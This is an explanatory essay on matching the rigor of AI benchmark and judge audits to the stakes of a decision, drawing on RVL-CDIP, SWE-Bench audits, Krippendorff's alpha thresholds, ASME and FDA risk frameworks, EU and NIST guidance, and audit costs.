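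Evaluators can often determine which of two systems scores higher by reviewing only the items that one passed and the other failed. Suppose that on a 200-item test, A alone passed 20 items and B alone passed 10. If 12 of A's 20 are defective and only one of B's 10 is, removing the defective items puts B ahead by 9 items to 8, after 30 reviews instead of 200. This works only if the evaluator removes defective items rather than repairing them. If a wrong answer key is corrected, an item that both systems failed may turn out to be one that B got right.

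RVL-CDIP, the collection of scanned pages from tobacco lawsuits, shows that a test can be good enough for one question but not for another. Larson and Leach list reported accuracies of 95.25 percent for the base version of LayoutLMv2 and 95.44 percent for that of its successor, LayoutLMv3. About 11.8 percent of the test labels are wrong or uncertain, so either model's accuracy on the other pages could be anywhere from about 95 to 100 percent. Leaving aside the duplicates, the test is sufficient for someone who needs 90 percent accuracy on such pages, but it can't show which model is better.

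### Which errors matter most

Whether the high or low end of the range matters more depends on what the test measures. Suppose a company has decided to add safeguards if a model can complete 80 percent of a set of cyberattack tasks. If the model scores 60 percent but 30 percent of the tasks are defective, its success rate on the sound ones could be as high as 86 percent, which is above the threshold. The score would also understate the model's ability if the grader rejected working attacks because they used an unexpected method.

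A judge that misses safety violations can pass a system that should fail. If 30 of 1,000 responses break a safety rule and the judge catches only half of them, the measured rate is 1.5 percent. If the limit is 2 percent, the system passes even though its true rate is 3 percent.

| What the test measures | The more dangerous error | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A useful skill that people will rely on | The grader accepts wrong work | Attempts that passed |
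| A dangerous ability | The grader rejects successful work | Attempts that failed |
| How often a system breaks a rule | The judge misses violations | Responses that the judge cleared |

For ordinary products, which error is worse depends on the customer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, and another about filtering out unqualified ones.

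Checking only the failed attempts raises the score, as in the earlier 200-task example. That may be acceptable for ruling out a dangerous ability, since overestimating the ability is the safer error. It isn't acceptable for a published score, which readers will use for other purposes.

### Four uses of a score

The table gives rough starting points for four common uses:

| Use | What a wrong score can cost | Reasonable checks |
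|---|---|---|
| Daily development | A wasted day, or a change that someone later reverses | A reference solution for each item, and regular reading of a few attempts |
| Choosing a product | A bad contract, or the cost of switching | A do-nothing run, a review of items on which the products differ, and human labels for each product if a judge grades them |
| Published comparison | Wrong decisions by many readers | All the gates, with the error rates, floor and ceiling beside the scores |
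| Release or safety decision | Harm to the public, which may be irreversible | All the gates, independent reviewers, and other evidence besides the score |

Developers can tolerate some faults because they mostly compare one version of a system with the next. If a wrong answer key makes both versions fail an item, the difference between their scores doesn't change. But a fault matters more when developers keep adjusting the system to raise its score. Anthropic warns that if a test checks only whether an agent searches the web when it should, developers may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. So Anthropic included questions in its own web search tests that the model should answer without searching.

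A buyer also has to consider whether the test resembles the intended use. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests gave the model only one attempt and didn't show its improvement on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built a new evaluation for agents. Grading the old tests more carefully wouldn't have revealed that improvement.

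The publisher of a comparison doesn't know which decisions readers will make. One reader may need to know whether a model scores above 50 percent, and another which of two models is better. Publishing the estimated defect rate lets both calculate their own bounds. The International Network also recommends using the same graders and scoring criteria for every model. Prompts may differ if the goal is to measure each model's best performance.

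For a release decision, an evaluator has to consider how an evaluation error could affect people who had no part in the decision. Such an error is also harder to correct later, especially if the developer publishes the model's weights and others download them.

### Agreement thresholds for judges

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban proposes minimum levels of Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement between raters, that rise with the stakes:

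| Purpose of the ratings | Minimum alpha |
|---|---|
| Exploring what a system can do | 0.67 |
| Scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk | 0.70 |
| Deciding on deployment, compliance or regulatory reports | 0.80 |

The lowest threshold comes from Krippendorff's own work on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Krippendorff considered 0.667 the minimum for tentative conclusions and 0.800 for reliable ones. Caban describes the other two thresholds as proposals and gives no evidence that decisions turn out better above them than below. The step from 0.67 to 0.70 is too small to make much practical difference.

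Caban applies the thresholds to the survey of 55 papers. The raters' alpha on whether each paper's statistic was suitable was 0.54, below even the exploratory level. The resulting estimate is that 80 percent of the papers used or reported such statistics badly. Because of the low alpha, Caban treats this estimate as uncertain and gives a range of 61 to 84 percent.

A judge can also meet an alpha threshold and still give a misleading score. The fire-safety judge discussed earlier had an alpha of about 0.74, high enough for safety scoring under Caban's proposal, but it made the score almost 10 points too low. That error doesn't matter if the system only has to score above 50 percent, but it could reverse the decision if the cutoff is 70 percent. To tell whether an error could change the decision, evaluators need the judge's sensitivity and specificity as well as alpha. Caban acknowledges part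 of this problem, warning that the alpha thresholds could become "compliance checkboxes" and that meeting one doesn't guarantee a valid measurement.

### Matching rigor to risk in medicine and engineering

Engineers have faced a similar question about computer simulations. *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (V&V 40, 2018) is a standard for medical device simulations from ASME, a society of mechanical engineers. The standard bases the required credibility on how much the decision relies on the simulation and how serious a wrong decision would be. ASME's V&V 40 committee considers it general enough for other fields.

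The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted this idea to AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), its draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The guidance combines two ratings into a level of risk. Model influence is how much the AI model contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be, including how likely that result is.

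The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone determines which trial participants can go home instead of staying in the hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, an AI system uses images to check whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right amount. A mistake could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, which makes the AI system's influence low and the risk medium.

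FDA recommends stricter performance criteria for high-risk models and may ask for much more information. This guidance isn't binding, and FDA still listed it as a draft in June 2026.

FDA wrote this for AI models, not for tests of them, but the same reasoning works if "model influence" is replaced with the influence of the test score. A company that releases a model solely because of one benchmark needs to check that benchmark very carefully. If it also has results from outside experts who tried to misuse the model, the benchmark has less influence. Collecting more evidence can therefore be an alternative to another audit, as long as the new evidence doesn't share the benchmark's faults. A second benchmark with the same judge and scaffold would add little protection.

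*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* describes a simulation with two uses. The consequence of an error was medium in both, but the simulation had more influence in one, which made that use riskier. The researchers applied the checks needed for the riskier use to both, but set a separate acceptance criterion for each. Evaluators could do the same with a benchmark used for both daily development and release decisions.

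Neither ASME nor FDA says how many items to audit or what error rate is acceptable. NAFEMS's *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work* contrasts ASME's V&V 40 with a NASA standard that prescribes a level of checking for each level of risk. Fixed levels are easier for an outsider to enforce, but V&V 40 gives organizations more freedom to fit the checks to the case. That freedom is a weakness if the organization choosing the level of checking also benefits from a favorable result, as an AI company does when it evaluates its own model.

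### Rules for AI evaluations

The closest thing to an official requirement for AI companies is the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the International Network, Appendix 3 requires companies to show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that the result isn't caused by faults in the test. The chapter also covers elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities. As Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes it, companies must use state-of-the-art methods, such as better scaffolds, tools or fine-tuning, and match the resources of people who might misuse the model. This addresses the same danger as looking for false rejections, because a poor scaffold can also hide a dangerous ability.

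The Code also requires independent evaluations, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Since that comparison depends partly on benchmark results, a faulty benchmark could exempt a model that needs outside testing. The benchmarks used in the comparison therefore deserve especially careful checks.

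The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission will begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

US guidance is also voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for public comments by March 31, 2026 on draft practices for testing language models. In August 2026, it sought comments on the TEVV-Athlon Framework, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for designing evaluations around an organization's goals.

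The International Network, whose guidance builds on NIST's draft about testing language models, tells evaluators to balance thoroughness against cost, for example when choosing the number of items. It leaves open whether evaluations that use less computing power count as good practice. It says more firmly that evaluators should compare automated graders with human judgments on a representative sample.

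AI companies have safety frameworks that tie decisions about a model to its measured abilities. OpenAI says its decisions under its Preparedness Framework depend on accurate measurement, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. But its audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives no maximum error rate for evaluations used in such decisions. A stated limit would let outsiders check whether an evaluation was good enough for the decision it supported.

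### What audits cost

The cost of a careful audit depends mainly on how much time experts spend on it:

| Audit | Items reviewed | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks | At least six engineers per task, or at least 828 reviews |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 flagged tasks | Five engineers per task, or 1,430 reviews |
| RVL-CDIP | 400,000 pages | Seven volunteers over about two years |
| Automated audit of bioinformatics tasks | 50 tasks | $14.38 for five language models, plus human review |

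OpenAI doesn't give the cost of its reviews. If each review took an engineer an hour, at $100 an hour, the human part of the SWE-Bench Pro audit would have cost $143,000. An automated audit of all 731 public tasks would cost about $212 at 29 cents per task, the rate for the bioinformatics tasks, though coding tasks could well cost more or less.

A cheap audit by a language model can't simply replace expert review. The tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* labels a finding "confirmed" when the language model reports at least 80 percent confidence, but the paper warns that these labels aren't calibrated probabilities and that experts still have to review the findings. The language models also missed some issues that experts had found.

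Reviewing the flagged tasks plus a random sample of the rest works better than doing either alone. OpenAI had engineers review only the 286 flagged tasks, which avoided 2,225 further reviews but could have missed faults in the other 445 tasks. Reviewing a random sample of 50 of those would have added 250 reviews, or about 17 percent, and given an estimate of how many faults the filter missed.

Sampling can save even more work on a large dataset. For RVL-CDIP, a random sample of 1,000 pages would have estimated the error rate to within about 2 percentage points, with one four-hundredth of the work. That would have been enough to show that the labels couldn't support rankings based on differences of less than a point. Correcting the labels did require the full review, and researchers can now use the corrected version without repeating it.

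Such a review is also more useful when more people rely on the test. Of the 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed, 23 tested document classification only on RVL-CDIP. Two years of checking can be worthwhile for a whole field even though it would make no sense for a single paper.

### Whether checking delays useful tests

Product developers concerned about the time this takes can start with a small evaluation. Anthropic recommends beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, and has seen teams delay building evaluations because they think they need hundreds. Early changes to an agent often have large effects, which a small test can detect. Waiting makes evaluations harder to build, because developers then have to work out the criteria for success from a finished system.

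This is good advice for early development. With 40 tasks, an improvement from 40 to 75 percent is clearly more than chance, while one from 50 to 55 percent could easily be luck. One person could also review all 40 tasks in ten hours, at 15 minutes each. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for each task, and tasks clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also doesn't take scores at face value until someone has read some of the attempts.

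The same 40 tasks would be too few for a later decision that depends on a small difference or a rare failure. Even if a system passes all 40, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7 percent on its failure rate, which is far too high for an agent that handles thousands of payments a day.

Delay is a more serious concern for safety tests, since a company may release a model before evaluators have finished validating the tests. But evaluators can report a confirmed success immediately. If an expert confirms that a model successfully carried out a dangerous attack, the model has that ability, no matter how many other items are broken. A low score is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because it could come from defective tasks, an overly strict grader or a poor scaffold. Evaluators can therefore spend most of their checking time on results that suggest a model is safe.
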